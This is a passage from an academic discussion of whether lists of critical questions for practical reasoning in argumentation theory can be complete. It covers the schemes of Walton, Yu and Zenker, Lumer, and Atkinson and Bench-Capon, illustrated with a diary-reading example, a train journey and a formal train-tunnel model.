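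Of these difficulties, only the unpredictability of situations gives us reason to expect that the list is missing questions. The others concern how to weigh the answers, and they would remain even if the list were exhaustive. The woman who wants to say goodbye to her friend may ask whether she can afford the fare and whether he will wait for her. If the answer to both is a doubtful yes, she still has to decide whether that is good enough. Provisional sufficiency therefore requires both the right questions and a standard for judging the answers.

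Blair's earlier paper, *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* (1998), seems more optimistic. It claims that if the answers to all the questions show that no rebutting condition applies, no reason remains to deny the conclusion. But the answers can show this only if the questions cover every rebutting condition, and in the same paper Blair asks how anyone is to decide when a list is complete.

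### A bad plan with good answers

Suppose Nadia wants to know what her flatmate really thinks of her. The flatmate is away until Monday and has left her diary on the kitchen table. Reading it would tell Nadia what she wants to know, so she plans to read it. She can answer Walton's four questions of 1996 as follows:

- Is there another way to find out? No, because her flatmate is too polite to say and confides in nobody else.
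- Can she do it? Yes, the diary has no lock.
- Does she have other goals that bear on the choice? No, she has a free evening and wants nothing that reading the diary would prevent.
- Would it have other consequences that bear on the choice? No, she will put the diary back exactly where it was and tell nobody, and she would rather know the truth even if it hurts.

What Nadia knows supports all four answers, and both premises of her argument are true. Adding a question for each premise, asking whether this is really her goal and whether the diary would reveal what she wants to know, would give the list premise coverage. She could answer yes to both, but the plan would still be bad because the diary is private. She needs no new information to see this, so the list would still lack provisional sufficiency.

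Some of the other lists handle this case better. Walton's 1990 question about whether the means is acceptable would reveal the problem if a critic read "acceptable" broadly enough. CQ9 would lead to an objection if the model included privacy as a value, though Nadia could dismiss that objection by ranking curiosity higher. Oren's question about violated norms would reveal the problem directly if the model included a norm against reading other people's diaries.

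### When questioning may stop

Walton and Godden conclude that an argument stays open until the dialogue closes, when the participants weigh all the evidence on both sides. This is not much help as a stopping rule without an account of when a dialogue should close. Walton (2005), in *Justification of Argumentation Schemes*, says that closing depends on the type of dialogue, its stage and its conditions for closure. He admits that the completeness problem remains unsolved. He also warns against stopping too soon, since the fallacy in using expert opinion is typically to cut off a critic's questions too hastily.

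Walton and Godden also offer a more definite rule, that questioning stops when someone cannot meet a burden of proof, a duty to support what they have claimed. In 2007, however, Godden and Walton limit this rule to a specific question and the exchange that follows directly from it. The rule could settle whether the traveller has dealt with the suggestion that he drive, but not whether the critic may then ask about the fare.

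In practical reasoning, a deadline often ends the discussion. The traveller has to stop considering objections by 2.30, and if he is still undecided then, he has in effect decided not to catch the train. The deadline gives him a stopping rule, but it doesn't ensure that he has asked enough questions.

### Acceptance conditions or a memory aid

How much a gap in a list matters depends on what the questions are for. Walton and Godden contrast the view that the questions state conditions an argument must meet to be acceptable with the view that they are a memory aid for critics. Walton and Reed describe the questions for expert opinion in the second way, as help for someone who is inclined to defer to an expert and can't think what to ask.

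Walton and Godden take their statement of the first view from Blair, who writes that the questions "must be answered appropriately" for an argument to be cogent. But in that passage Blair is summarising Walton and two Dutch theorists, Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst. His own view is closer to the memory aid, as Walton and Godden partly acknowledge in a footnote. He describes the questions as a checklist of circumstances that commonly derail an argument, and thinks people should choose them for their usefulness, so the same scheme can have several good lists for different purposes. He doubts that a complete set of questions for every type of occasion would be useful in practice, since the sets would overlap heavily.

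Pinto goes further. According to Godden and Walton, he denies that merely posing a critical question has any force, and thinks the questions point to where a critic might find evidence against an argument. Godden and Walton agree that the questions can point to such evidence, but maintain that posing one can also suspend an argument until its proponent answers. In their view, the proponent must be able to answer any critical question that someone poses, but people can accept the conclusion before every question has been posed. Hernández (2023) argues in *Disentangling Critical Questions from Argument Schemes* that tying the questions to schemes, as both sides do, has harmed research on schemes.

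Even the claim that every question must have a good answer needs some care in practical reasoning. People can often achieve a goal in another way, and a plan can still be good if the alternative is worse. The condition can therefore only be that the proponent has an adequate reply when someone mentions an alternative, not that none exists.

Suppose Nadia proposes her plan to a third flatmate, who checks it against Walton's four questions. If he uses them as a memory aid, they won't remind him that the diary is private, though he can still raise that objection. But he has to accept the plan if he assumes the questions cover every condition a plan must meet. Treating them only as necessary conditions wouldn't oblige him to accept it, because a plan could meet them all and still fail a condition that isn't listed.

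Walton and Godden note that in law, a jury may decline to draw a conclusion even if no one has challenged the argument for it. Good answers to the critical questions then allow jurors to accept the conclusion without requiring them to, and their own judgement can make up for a gap in the list. A software agent that relies on a list has no such judgement, so the list works as a set of acceptance conditions even if its designer meant it as a memory aid.

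### Missing, unasked, unanswered and vague questions

People can also accept a bad plan when the list contains the right question. Walton and Reed mention a case in which the parents of a sick child wanted to ask how they could help. The doctors dismissed the parents' claims as "anecdotal", suggesting that the parents had no right to discuss medical treatment. The critical questions for expert opinion were available, but the doctors kept the parents from asking them, and a longer list would not have helped. A critic can also have a sensible reason to leave a question unasked. Godden and Walton point out that the critic may prefer to move on and return to it later, or may have a stronger argument for the opposite conclusion.

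Sometimes a critic asks the right question and nobody knows the answer. Suppose the third flatmate asks Nadia whether the diary's owner would notice, and she doesn't know. Walton and Godden would say that her unanswered question suspends her argument. Wyner, in *Questions, Arguments, and Natural Language Semantics*, argues that questions do not attack schemes, although answers to them might. On that view, her argument stands until someone finds out that the owner would notice. On both views, she needs information rather than another question on the list.

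It can be hard to tell whether a list lacks a question or states it too vaguely. Walton's question about other consequences arguably covers Nadia's plan, because reading the diary would result in a violation of privacy. But the reading itself is the wrong, so a critic looking for later effects could easily miss it.

Walton and Reed discuss a similar difficulty with a textbook example, in which someone concludes that tobacco is not addictive because the chairman of a tobacco company said so in testimony to Congress. The listed question about whether he is personally reliable applies, but the critic must also ask whether he is biased to identify the exact fault. A person can often supply that more specific question, but a program can apply a question only in the form its designer has given it, so a question too vague to be turned into a test has the same effect as a missing one.

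## Attempts to find a list that fits every argument

People can use a list of critical questions for practical reasoning only once they recognise an argument as practical reasoning, and some other kinds of argument have no list. The standard collection, by Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno, contains 104 schemes including sub-schemes, and Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton’s Argument Schemes*, counts 49 that have no critical questions. One way around both problems is to look for questions that apply to any argument because of what all arguments have in common. Such a list would also cover practical reasoning, and its author wouldn't have to foresee the particular ways in which plans go wrong.

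Shiyang Yu and Frank Zenker proposed a list of this kind in 2020 and called it "arguably both complete and applicable". The list doesn't depend on any particular scheme, so it also avoids the tie between questions and schemes that Hernández considers harmful.

### Questions drawn from the form of an argument

Yu and Zenker start from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of arguments. In one of Toulmin's examples, the claim is that Petersen is not a Roman Catholic, and the data are that he is a Swede. The warrant, Toulmin's term for the general rule connecting the two, is that a Swede is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic. The backing, which supports the warrant, is the tiny proportion of Catholics among Swedes.

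A critic can deny the data, the claim or the warrant. She can also deny the conditional "if the data, then the claim", or a further conditional which says that if the warrant holds, so does the first conditional. Yu and Zenker reduce these five targets to three by using a simpler form, "premise; if premise, then conclusion; so conclusion". The warrant and both conditionals concern the step from data to claim, so one question about the step can cover them. The three basic questions are then whether the data, the step and the claim are each correct.

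The full list expands these into seven questions in a fixed order, with an instruction for what to do after each answer. The labels in the table are only for reference.

| Label | Question | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Are the data correct? | Yes: go on. No or unclear: stop, negative |
| Category | In which category do the data place their subject? | Clear: go on. Unclear: stop, negative |
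| Relation | What relation connects the data to the claim? | Clear: go on. Unclear: stop, negative |
| Necessity | Does the relation hold necessarily? | Yes: stop, positive. No or unclear: go on |
| Exceptions | Does the subject belong to an exceptional class within its category? | Yes: stop, negative. No: stop, positive. Unclear: go on |
| Further data | Can anyone offer further relevant data? | Yes: add them and start again. No: go on. Unclear: stop, negative |
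| Counter-arguments | Are there other arguments against the claim? | Yes: weigh the arguments for and against. No: stop, positive |

In Petersen's case, the category is Swedes and the relation is that Swedes are almost never Catholic. This relation doesn't necessarily hold, so the evaluator has to consider exceptional classes, such as Swedes whose parents came from Poland. If she can't tell whether Petersen belongs to one, she looks for more data about him and then for other arguments against the claim.

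The case for completeness has roughly four steps:

1. Any argument can take the bare form.
2. An argument in that form has three parts, namely a premise, a conditional and a conclusion.
3. Every criticism of the argument must concern at least one of the three.
4. The list has a question about each part, so no criticism falls outside it.

In presumptive arguments, the conditional normally means "if the premise, then usually the conclusion", so the premise and the conditional can both be true while the conclusion is false. The question about the conclusion would be redundant only if the conditional had no exceptions, because a true premise and a true conditional would then guarantee a true conclusion.

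Formal work on argumentation recognises the same three targets. In *On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments in Abstract and Instantiated Argumentation* (2018), an attack can undermine a premise, rebut a conclusion or undercut the rule that links them. Walton's questions are spread unevenly across these targets. Lumer sorts the collection's 168 questions and similar entries by function. He counts 81 that concern the truth or justification of a premise, 77 that concern the step to the conclusion and only 3 that attack the conclusion directly. He finds the function of the remaining 7 unclear.

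Criticisms of plans also fit the three targets. Someone who tells Kenny's traveller to drive to London accepts that he wants to be there and that the 2.30 would get him there, but denies that he should therefore take the train. However, one can know what an objection is aimed at without knowing what the objection is. The three targets cover objections much as the guessing-game question "Animal, vegetable or mineral?" covers nearly every object without identifying any of them.

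### Nadia's diary plan under the general list

Nadia wants to read her flatmate's diary to find out what the flatmate thinks of her, and she had good answers to all four of Walton's 1996 questions. The general list gives her more chances to notice that the plan is wrong, but she can still fail to notice.

The data are that she wants to know and that the diary would tell her, and both are correct. They put reading the diary in the category of acts that would get the agent something she wants. The relation is that people should normally do such acts. This can have exceptions, so she has to decide whether reading the diary is one.

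If Nadia counts invasions of privacy as exceptions, the evaluation ends negatively and the list has worked. If she isn't sure what counts as an exception, she goes on to the question about further data, where she can add that the diary is private. She could also raise this at the question about counter-arguments. But she may think of an exception only as an act that is impossible or wouldn't get her what she wants. She then answers with a clear no, for which the instruction is to stop with a positive evaluation, so she never considers other arguments against the plan.

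One could prevent this by defining an exception as any act the agent has sufficient reason not to do. Nadia couldn't then give a correct answer that overlooked her flatmate's privacy. But to answer, she would first have to know whether there was sufficient reason against the plan, which is what she is trying to find out.

A simpler repair is to change the instruction so that a clear "no" leads to the remaining questions. Since Nadia knows that the diary is private, "no" isn't a good answer to the question about counter-arguments. With this change, it seems that good answers to all the list's questions would be enough for accepting a plan for now, which isn't true of the published lists. However, the instruction after "yes" is to weigh the arguments for and against, and the list contains no standard for doing that.

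Two other instructions fit practical reasoning less well than reasoning about facts. An evaluator who can't tell whether further relevant data exist has to stop with a negative evaluation. This does little harm in Petersen's case, since the evaluator can leave his religion undecided. But Kenny's traveller has to decide before the train leaves. If he rejects the argument for taking the 2.30 because there might be something he hasn't heard about, he will miss it.

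There is also no instruction for someone who can't tell whether other arguments against the claim exist, although people are often in that position. Nadia can honestly say that no other argument has occurred to her. If that counts as answering "no", the evaluation ends positively even if she has barely thought about it.

### Coverage and guidance

The question about counter-arguments is general enough to cover the flatmate's privacy, an unaffordable fare and a failed signal without mentioning any of them. Suppose one critic asks only whether anything counts against Nadia's plan, while another asks whether it would violate someone's rights. The second critic will miss the problem with a plan that is merely too expensive, but is far more likely than the first to notice that Nadia's plan would violate the flatmate's privacy.

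Much of the practical appeal of critical questions depends on this kind of guidance. According to *TRACE*, an evaluator doesn't have to invent objections, only find the right list for the argument and record which questions the arguer answered, which she dodged and which defeat the argument. *TRACE* uses the lists as a low-effort first screen and leaves the final verdict to more formal tests. With the general list, most of the evaluator's remaining work is inventing the objections.

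The general list also omits likelihood, as do most lists for practical reasoning. Its question about necessity only distinguishes relations that always hold from those that don't, so a plan with a 99 per cent chance of success gets the same answer as one with a 51 per cent chance. Toulmin's warrant about Swedes includes the words "almost certainly", but no question on the list concerns how strong such a qualification is. A critic can still argue against the claim by objecting that the plan will probably fail, but she has to think of that objection herself.

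Some proposals for general use claim less. *Bridging dialogic pedagogy and argumentation theory through critical questions* offers teachers a set of questions for assessing arguments and describes it as "(mostly) comprehensive". That may be enough in a classroom, where students can discuss the questions and add their own objections.

### Deriving specific questions from general ones

If specific questions followed from the general ones, a list could have both coverage and guidance. Yu and Zenker hope for something like this. They treat their list as a basis for finding questions for particular schemes, and think doing so should bring an exhaustive list of such questions closer.

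Zenker and Yu (2022) apply the approach to arguments from authority in which someone who knows about a subject asserts a proposition. They report that it improves the evaluation of these arguments and shows how to make similar improvements for other schemes. But a list can improve without becoming exhaustive, and moving from general to specific questions is harder for practical reasoning than it appears.

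The first questions are easy to write because they come directly from the premises. A practical argument states a goal and claims that an action would achieve it, so the general question about data becomes two specific ones, whether this is really the agent's goal and whether the action would achieve it. For the longer scheme of Atkinson and colleagues, the same method produces questions about the circumstances, the consequences, the goal and the value.

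The derivation fails at the question about exceptions. To make this question specific, one has to know what kinds of exception there are, such as actions that are impossible, actions with a better alternative and actions with terrible side effects. That knowledge has to come from experience of how plans fail, which Walton and later writers also drew on, because the question "Is this an exception?" doesn't identify the kinds. A derived list would therefore probably omit the same things as the lists it drew on, even though its starting point omitted nothing. The questions about further data and counter-arguments raise the same difficulty.

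There is another way to proceed, which is to divide the general question instead of looking for examples. Any reason against an action either concerns the action's consequences or it doesn't. Consequences either affect the agent or affect only other people, and they come either within a day or later. These divisions produce five questions:

- Is there a bad consequence for the agent within a day?
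- Is there a bad consequence for the agent later?
- Is there a bad consequence only for others within a day?
- Is there a bad consequence only for others later?
- Is there a reason against the action that has nothing to do with its consequences?

Together, these questions cover every objection. The first four also give some direction, since a critic can think about tomorrow and then about next year. But the fifth still gives almost none, and it is the one that covers the objection that reading someone's diary is wrong whether or not she finds out.

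One could divide the fifth question further, into a question about reasons that concern a promise and a question about all other reasons, and then divide the second question the same way for privacy. Each division adds guidance but leaves a final question that covers fewer reasons and is just as vague. Dropping that question would make the list incomplete again, unless whoever wrote the list already knew every kind of reason that could arise. That is possible in a formal model with a fixed set of values, but not in ordinary decisions.

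### Turning questions into premises

Becker reads most critical questions as implicit premises, which suggests a different test of completeness. He notes the undisputed point that someone who accepts the premises of a deductively valid argument has to accept its conclusion. By that standard, a theory of schemes and questions can seem too loose to show whether an argument is rational. If the questions became premises, one could add premises until the argument was valid. A missing question would then leave the argument invalid.

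Kenny's traveller could add that the 2.30 is running, that no other way of getting to London is better, that he has nothing better to do and that he can afford the fare. The argument still isn't valid, because he could accept all this and decide not to go because he has promised to wait at home for a visitor. If he adds that he has made no such promise, there may be some other reason to stay. To make the argument valid by adding premises, he needs one like "and nothing else counts decisively against going". This has the same content as the general question about counter-arguments, and he would have to check it in the same way.

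He could also make the argument valid by adding "if all this is true, I should take the 2.30". But that conditional is true only if he hasn't left out anything important. He can use logic to see that the argument needs such a premise, but not to decide whether to believe it. Becker's reading would make the arguer's assumptions more explicit, but it would not make it easier to discover that one of them was false.

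In *Designing Critical Questions for Argumentation Schemes*, Baumtrog pairs questions with premises, partly so that premises are used to introduce considerations and questions to scrutinise them. The completeness problem then becomes whether the premises include every relevant consideration, because no question will address one they leave out.

This can still be an improvement, because the person making the argument has to address the issue first. If the scheme had a premise that the action wrongs nobody, Nadia would have to assert that reading the diary wrongs nobody before she could draw her conclusion. With a separate list of questions, she doesn't have to mention this until someone else brings it up. However, the premise helps only because whoever wrote it thought of wronging people, and a scheme with many such premises would be tedious to use for small decisions.

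### Linking questions to other schemes

*A Network of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions* (Pyon and Ri, 2022) discusses in detail a further disadvantage of general questions for an argument's proponent. When the question is whether the agent has other, more important goals, a critic can settle it by giving one example. The proponent can't settle it in her favour by rejecting that example, because there might be others.

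Pyon and Ri suggest two responses. Critics should make such questions specific, asking whether a particular goal is preferable rather than whether there are other goals. For example, a critic might ask Nadia whether keeping her flatmate's trust matters more than knowing what the flatmate thinks. Alternatively, the proponent can list the possibilities and show that each fails.

Both responses make the question easier to answer. But a critic who asks about the flatmate's trust must already have thought of it, and a proponent can list only the possibilities she has thought of. The general version is hard to answer because it also covers goals that nobody has mentioned. A specific version loses that coverage, even if critics can use it with any goal.

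Pyon and Ri's main proposal is to connect the schemes with one another. Existing collections only attach questions to each scheme, so someone who has found a weak point in an argument gets no help in building an argument about it. Pyon and Ri also attach schemes to each question, chosen to suit its subject. For example, an argument from correlation can support an answer about causes, but not an answer about whether an action is desirable. Their prototype has the practical reasoning scheme at its centre.

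Such a network can take a critic beyond any single list. Suppose the critic asks about the consequences of the farewell trip to London, and the traveller replies that taking the 1.30 would have a good consequence, since the traveller would see her friend. This reply is an argument from positive consequences, so the network leads the critic to that scheme's question about how likely the consequence is. *On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments in Abstract and Instantiated Argumentation* similarly describes critical questions as pointers to counter-arguments that may themselves fit schemes.

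But the connections lead only to schemes that someone has included. If none of those schemes concerned rights or privacy, a critic could follow every connection from Nadia's plan without finding what was wrong with it. The size of the network might even make the critic more confident that the plan had no flaw.

### Lumer's objection

Lumer also says that Walton's approach is incomplete, but his criterion of completeness concerns types of argument, not the questions attached to them. He holds that a good theory should have a type of argument for every kind of proposition that people can argue for, and should cover all the good forms of argument for each proposition. A collection of schemes could meet this criterion even if the questions attached to every scheme were poor, and Walton's questions could be complete for practical reasoning even if thousands of other schemes were missing.

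Lumer thinks the collection falls far short of his own standard. He estimates that it contains less than 1 per cent of the schemes one could produce in the same style, and possibly no more than one in a thousand. He notes that it lacks, among others, schemes for arguments from historical sources, comprehensive justifications of actions, and arguments that one action is better than all the alternatives.

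Yu (2025), in *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure*, by contrast, considers the same collection comprehensive enough and sees no compelling evidence that any argument falls outside it. The two are partly applying different standards, since a few broad schemes could cover every argument without giving each form its own scheme. Yu also needs the schemes for a different purpose, to decide whether an argument's premises support its conclusion jointly or separately. It rarely matters for that purpose which scheme a borderline argument belongs to, but it can matter a great deal to someone choosing critical questions, because different schemes come with different questions.

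Lumer's more basic complaint is that Walton's schemes lack an adequate foundation in epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief. Lumer thinks a theory should start from the purpose of argument, which he takes to be leading people to justified and acceptable beliefs, and derive its standards from it. Walton instead collected arguments from real discussions, grouped them and judged how good they were, apparently by intuition. He also seems to have considered how many objections people raised to such arguments, how quickly and how often.

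In Lumer's view, most of the schemes are therefore unsound as standards, since an argument can satisfy one without its conclusion being true, probably true or close to the truth. His description of Walton's method also suggests why lists of questions have gaps. A list based on past objections will tend to lack whatever critics have usually overlooked.

Lumer also requires a theory to be reliable, meaning that different people who apply its standards to the same argument get the same result. If one flatmate brings up privacy and another doesn't, then on Walton's account Nadia's argument fails in the first conversation and succeeds in the second, although nothing about the plan has changed. A defender of Walton can correctly reply that the argument is only provisionally acceptable in either conversation, but this doesn't help Nadia decide which result to trust.

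Walton later offered a justification based on purpose. In 2013, he and Giovanni Sartor argued that good arguments guide people with limited time and information to true beliefs and correct choices. Lumer considers this close to his own approach but objects that they don't require the true beliefs to be justified.

Lumer takes Walton's scheme for practical inference as his main example and compares it with one designed on epistemological principles. He holds that a justification of any instrument should show that its result is worth having, weigh its other relevant effects, good and bad, and show that no other instrument would be better.

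These requirements would make Kenny's traveller compare the train with the car, take the fare into account and explain why being in London at 4.15 is worth the trouble. In Walton's scheme he can draw his conclusion from the goal and the means, and these matters come up only if someone asks about them. In Lumer's approach they are part of the justification, so leaving out a serious side effect is a fault in the traveller's argument even if nobody notices.

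This is a better account of what a complete justification would contain, but it is less clear that it helps anyone produce one. The traveller has to include every relevant effect. The failed signal and the forgotten visitor are both relevant, but this requirement doesn't remind the traveller of either. Lumer accepts that a practical standard may give up a little effectiveness for simplicity. But any simplification that limits which effects the traveller has to consider will raise the question of what it leaves out.

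### A limited list as a better procedure

Isabela Fairclough, who studies political argument, defends a finite, ordered set of critical questions for practical reasoning. She claims only that working through the questions improves how people decide, not that it guarantees the best decision. To refute this, a critic would have to show that people do no better with the questions than without them, or that some other set would help them more. Finding a bad plan that passes all the questions wouldn't be enough.

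The defence also gives a reason to care about the order of the questions, even though order doesn't affect whether a list is complete. People often run out of time, so a question about irreversible harm may do more good near the top of a list than a question about efficiency. In Yu and Zenker's list, the order matters even with plenty of time, because a confident answer about exceptions can end the evaluation before anyone considers other arguments against the plan.

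Whether a set of questions improves decisions is an empirical matter and may depend on who uses them. Even Walton's four questions probably help a lot when people would otherwise consider only whether a plan achieves its goal. They may add little for an experienced committee that already considers drawbacks and alternatives, and could do some harm if its members stopped looking for objections after answering all four.

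## Completeness relative to an agent's model of the world

A complete list seems more achievable for a formal model than for ordinary decisions, because the designer has written down everything the model contains. In *Argumentation Schemes: From Informal Logic to Computational Models*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson "hope to determine a complete list" by systematically questioning each element of their scheme, each connection between elements and each possible alternative.

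### The parts of the transition model

The transition model that Atkinson and Bench-Capon used to restate their questions in 2007 is called an "action-based alternating transition system with values" (AATS+V). It extends a structure that Michael Wooldridge and Wiebe van der Hoek devised for systems in which several agents act at once. *States, goals and values* borrows Wooldridge and van der Hoek's example, in which an eastbound and a westbound train run on separate circular tracks. Both tracks pass through the same narrow tunnel, and the trains crash if they are in it together.

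| Part | Symbol | In the train example | Questions that test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Q | The nine combinations of the trains' positions | CQ12, CQ14 |
| Initial state | q₀ | Both trains are away from the tunnel | CQ1 |
| Agents | Ag | The two trains | None |
| Actions | Acᵢ, one set for each agent | Each train can move or idle | CQ13 |
| Preconditions | ρ | Neither train can move after a crash | CQ1 |
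| Transitions | τ | If both are waiting and both move, they crash | CQ2, CQ17 |
| Propositions | Φ | "The eastbound train is waiting" and five others | CQ15 |
| Interpretation | π | Which of the six propositions are true in each state | CQ3 |
| Values | V | Progress and safety | CQ16 |
| Value labels | δ | Moving promotes progress, and a crash demotes safety | CQ4, CQ8–CQ10 |

Each of the two trains is away from the tunnel, waiting to enter it or in it, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 states. The six propositions have 2⁶ = 64 combinations of truth values, but the model leaves out those in which a train is in two places or nowhere. In each state the trains have four joint actions, since each can move or idle. For every pair of states and every value, δ labels the change from one state to the other + if it promotes the value, − if it demotes it and = if it does neither.

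The four questions missing from the table, CQ5 to CQ7 and CQ11, concern alternatives. A program answers them by searching the other joint actions.

### How the questions follow from the model

The derivation is easiest to see in the 2006 version of the scheme, which uses a simpler model. Atkinson and colleagues assume finite sets of actions, propositions, states, goals and values. An argument for doing A in circumstances R requires four statements to be true:

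1. R is the case.
2. Performing A in R results in state S.
3. The goal G is true in S.
4. Achieving G promotes the value v.

Denying these statements one at a time gives the attacks behind CQ1 to CQ4 and their stronger variants. For example, someone who denies the second statement can also say what A would actually lead to, and then add that this result would fail to achieve the goal or would demote the value.

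In other attacks, the critic accepts the four statements. The critic can look for an alternative, which is a different action B that leads to the same state, achieves the same goal or promotes the same value. The critic can also look for a side effect of A, which is something else that is true in S and demotes a value, or for an action that promotes a different value and is incompatible with A. Including all variants, the 2006 paper defines 34 attacks.

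The last five are the impossibility attacks. In formal terms, the critic claims that A isn't in the set of actions, that R or S isn't in the set of states, that G isn't in the set of goals, or that v isn't in the set of values. "Impossible" therefore means only that the critic's sets don't contain the item. A critic can use these attacks to challenge something in the argument, but not to object that the sets leave something out. For example, CQ16 lets a critic reject a value, but no question lets a critic object that V lacks one. CQ17 covers whether the other train will do its part, but no question covers whether a third train uses the tunnel, which is why the entry for agents is "None".

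A richer model would yield further questions, as Oren's model does for norms.

### What a proof would have to show

CQ1 to CQ17 come close to model coverage, since only the set of agents has no question about it. But a designer would want a stronger guarantee that whenever the model contains grounds for criticising an argument, some question reveals them. Proving this requires a definition of such grounds, or faults, that doesn't refer to the questions. If a fault were defined as whatever one of the seventeen questions would reveal, the proof would be trivial and would give the designer no reassurance.

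One kind of faulty argument makes a false claim about the model, such as naming the wrong current state or the wrong result. The 2007 definitions of CQ1 to CQ4 miss some of these claims, so what should be a completeness proof of a few lines fails. The formal CQ1 misses cases where the agent is wrong about its current state but can still perform the action. The scheme in Atkinson and Bench-Capon requires the goal to be false now and true afterwards, but their formal CQ3 checks only that it is true afterwards, so an argument for achieving something the agent already has would pass. Both gaps are easy to close by rewording the conditions.

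The other kind of fault is a reason against the action that the argument doesn't mention. A reasonable standard here is whether an agent that considered the whole map, its labels and its own value ranking would still choose the action. The 2007 list fails this test because its questions cover nothing beyond the next state. Suppose an action leads safely to a state from which every transition demotes safety. The model includes those later transitions, but none of the seventeen questions is about them. Atkinson and Bench-Capon designed their look-ahead schemes for cases like this.

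Comparing the definitions also shows that some questions are redundant. Since δ gives each transition only one label per value, a transition that promotes friendship can't also demote it. A critic using CQ8 asks whether the action has a side effect that demotes the value it promotes, so this objection can't succeed against an argument that describes the model correctly. If the critic's own model has a minus sign where the argument has a plus, CQ4 already applies. The redundancy comes from a limit of the model, which can't represent a farewell visit that both pleases a friend and embarrasses him.

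CQ5 is redundant for a different reason. Value labels depend only on the states before and after an action, so any other way of reaching the same state promotes the same value, and CQ7 already covers it.

No proof of coverage seems to have been published. *Computational Modelling of Practical Reasoning Using Transition Diagrams* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Al-Abdulkarim, 2016) still lists formal proofs as future work. The plan is to restate the approach in an established formal framework and show that it satisfies conditions such as logical consistency. That would be useful, but it wouldn't prove coverage, because a program could draw consistent conclusions without ever checking for side effects.

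For one small model, a designer could check every case instead of finding a general proof. Leaving aside the crash, the train model has 8 states with 4 joint actions each, or 32 transitions. With two values, there are at most 64 combinations of a transition and a value to argue from. A computer could go through them all and compare the result of asking the questions with the choice the agent would make from the whole model. This would establish coverage for the train model, but not for one with a third value or a longer tunnel.

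### Four questions about goals

CQ3, CQ4, CQ6 and CQ15 lose content in the 2007 model because a goal there is just a selection of propositions that the agent wants to be true or false. Such a goal can be satisfied in only one way, and two agents who agree on a state cannot dispute whether that state satisfies the goal. Atkinson and Bench-Capon acknowledge that CQ3 therefore reduces to CQ2.

The 2016 repair in *States, goals and values* adds two sets of rules. One of them, Θ, contains definitions, such as defining a crash as both trains being in the tunnel. A goal can now be a defined term that different states can satisfy. For example, someone who walks into a bar on a hot day may want to quench his thirst, and either lager or water would do.

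The other set of rules, Δ, replaces the fixed labels of δ. Each rule determines how a transition affects a value, based on whether some goal holds before and after it. Under a rule for safety, for example, a transition might demote safety if there is a crash after it but not before. The rules can also cover ending something bad, keeping something good and continuing to avoid something bad.

The four questions then have more content:

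- CQ3 asks whether the goal follows from the definitions and the facts of the resulting state.
- CQ4 asks whether the rules in Δ support the claim that the value is promoted.
- CQ6 requires an alternative that achieves the goal and also promotes a value, since merely reaching the desired state isn't enough.
- CQ15 asks whether the goal has a definition and whether any state could satisfy it. One can define a square circle, but no state contains one.

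The improvement to CQ4 is the most useful. In one example, Mary and Jane are each offered a better job in Australia, and each has a partner who will stay in Britain. They agree on the facts and have the same values, but under Jane's rules success promotes happiness, while under Mary's rules separation demotes it. The 2007 model could record only that they labelled the move differently. With the improved CQ4, Mary can ask whether Jane will really be happy so far from her partner, and Jane can ask whether Mary will regret the lost career.

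### Harms that nobody recorded

The last clause of Δ makes every transition neutral (=) for a value unless another rule gives it a different label, so the designer of the train model can write a few rules instead of 64 separate labels. But none of the three labels means "not known". A transition gets the label = both when someone has looked for a harm and ruled it out and when nobody has considered whether there is one.

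Suppose a program models Nadia's plan to read her flatmate's diary. Its values include privacy, and it has a rule that opening someone else's letters demotes privacy, but it has no rule about diaries. The program therefore treats reading the diary as neutral for privacy and finds no side effect when it asks CQ9. It produces no objection, even though it has the right question and the right value.

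The default rests on an argument from ignorance, in which an agent that knows of no harm concludes that there is none. Bench-Capon and Atkinson discuss the same pattern in older logic programs, which treat a statement as false if they can't prove it. This is legitimate only under the closed-world assumption that the program contains everything relevant. They suggest treating that assumption as a critical question. They also think that questions such as whether anyone has made an appropriate effort to find the information should go to the program's designer, and that users will trust the program's conclusions only if they are confident the designer has dealt with those questions.

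They don't apply this to Δ, but it applies there too. Someone should ask whether the designer has made a serious attempt to list the ways each value can be harmed. That question isn't among the seventeen, and an agent with only the rules couldn't answer it.

### A program that criticises plans

In *Model Based Critique of Justifications for Action*, Wyner, Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe a working program that applies the questions to a proposal. Their running example is a government policy on speed cameras. The program stores the states, the joint actions and, for each transition, separate lists of the values it promotes and demotes. Another agent or a person proposes an action, and the program runs a series of tests on it. Failing some tests is a fatal objection, while failing others produces only a warning.

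| Test | Questions | Result if the test finds a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Is the proposer right about the current state, and is the action possible in it? | CQ1, CQ13 | Fatal if the action is impossible; otherwise a warning |
| Does the action have the stated effects? | CQ1, CQ2 | Fatal if the value is no longer promoted; otherwise a warning |
| Does the action promote the stated value? | CQ4 | Fatal |
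| Does it also demote that value? | CQ8 | Fatal |
| Does it demote another value? | CQ9 | Warning |
| Could another action promote the stated value? | CQ7 | Warning |
| Does it mean missing a chance to promote another value? | CQ11 | Warning |
| Could the value go unpromoted because others act differently? | CQ17 | Warning |

The program fixes some defects in the 2007 definitions. It detects a mistake about the current state even when the action is still possible, and it can apply CQ8 because the same value can appear in both of a transition's lists.

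A fatal objection ends the critique. After a warning about a side effect, an alternative or a missed opportunity, the proposer decides whether to continue. Whether an objection is fatal depends largely on whether a ranking of values can settle it, since no ranking can justify an action that fails to promote its intended value. The warning about other agents is an exception. The proposer may think they are unlikely to act differently, or may consider the risk worth taking, and the program has no probabilities with which to check that judgement.

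These tests cover nine of the seventeen questions. Wyner and colleagues explain that six of the other eight concern either parts of the model that both sides share or goals, which the model doesn't represent. The remaining two are CQ5, which is redundant in the 2007 model, and CQ10, which challenges the reason for an action rather than the action itself. The count of nine therefore understates how well the program covers its own model.

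Two tests that each seem sensible can still both miss a possible crash. Suppose both trains are waiting and the eastbound train proposes to move, expecting the other to idle. A side-effects test that checks only the expected result finds no harm, because the trains don't crash if the other one idles. The test for CQ17 checks for joint actions in which the proposer does the same thing but the stated value is not promoted. If both trains move, they crash, but the eastbound train still promotes progress by moving, so on this reading the CQ17 test doesn't flag the crash either.

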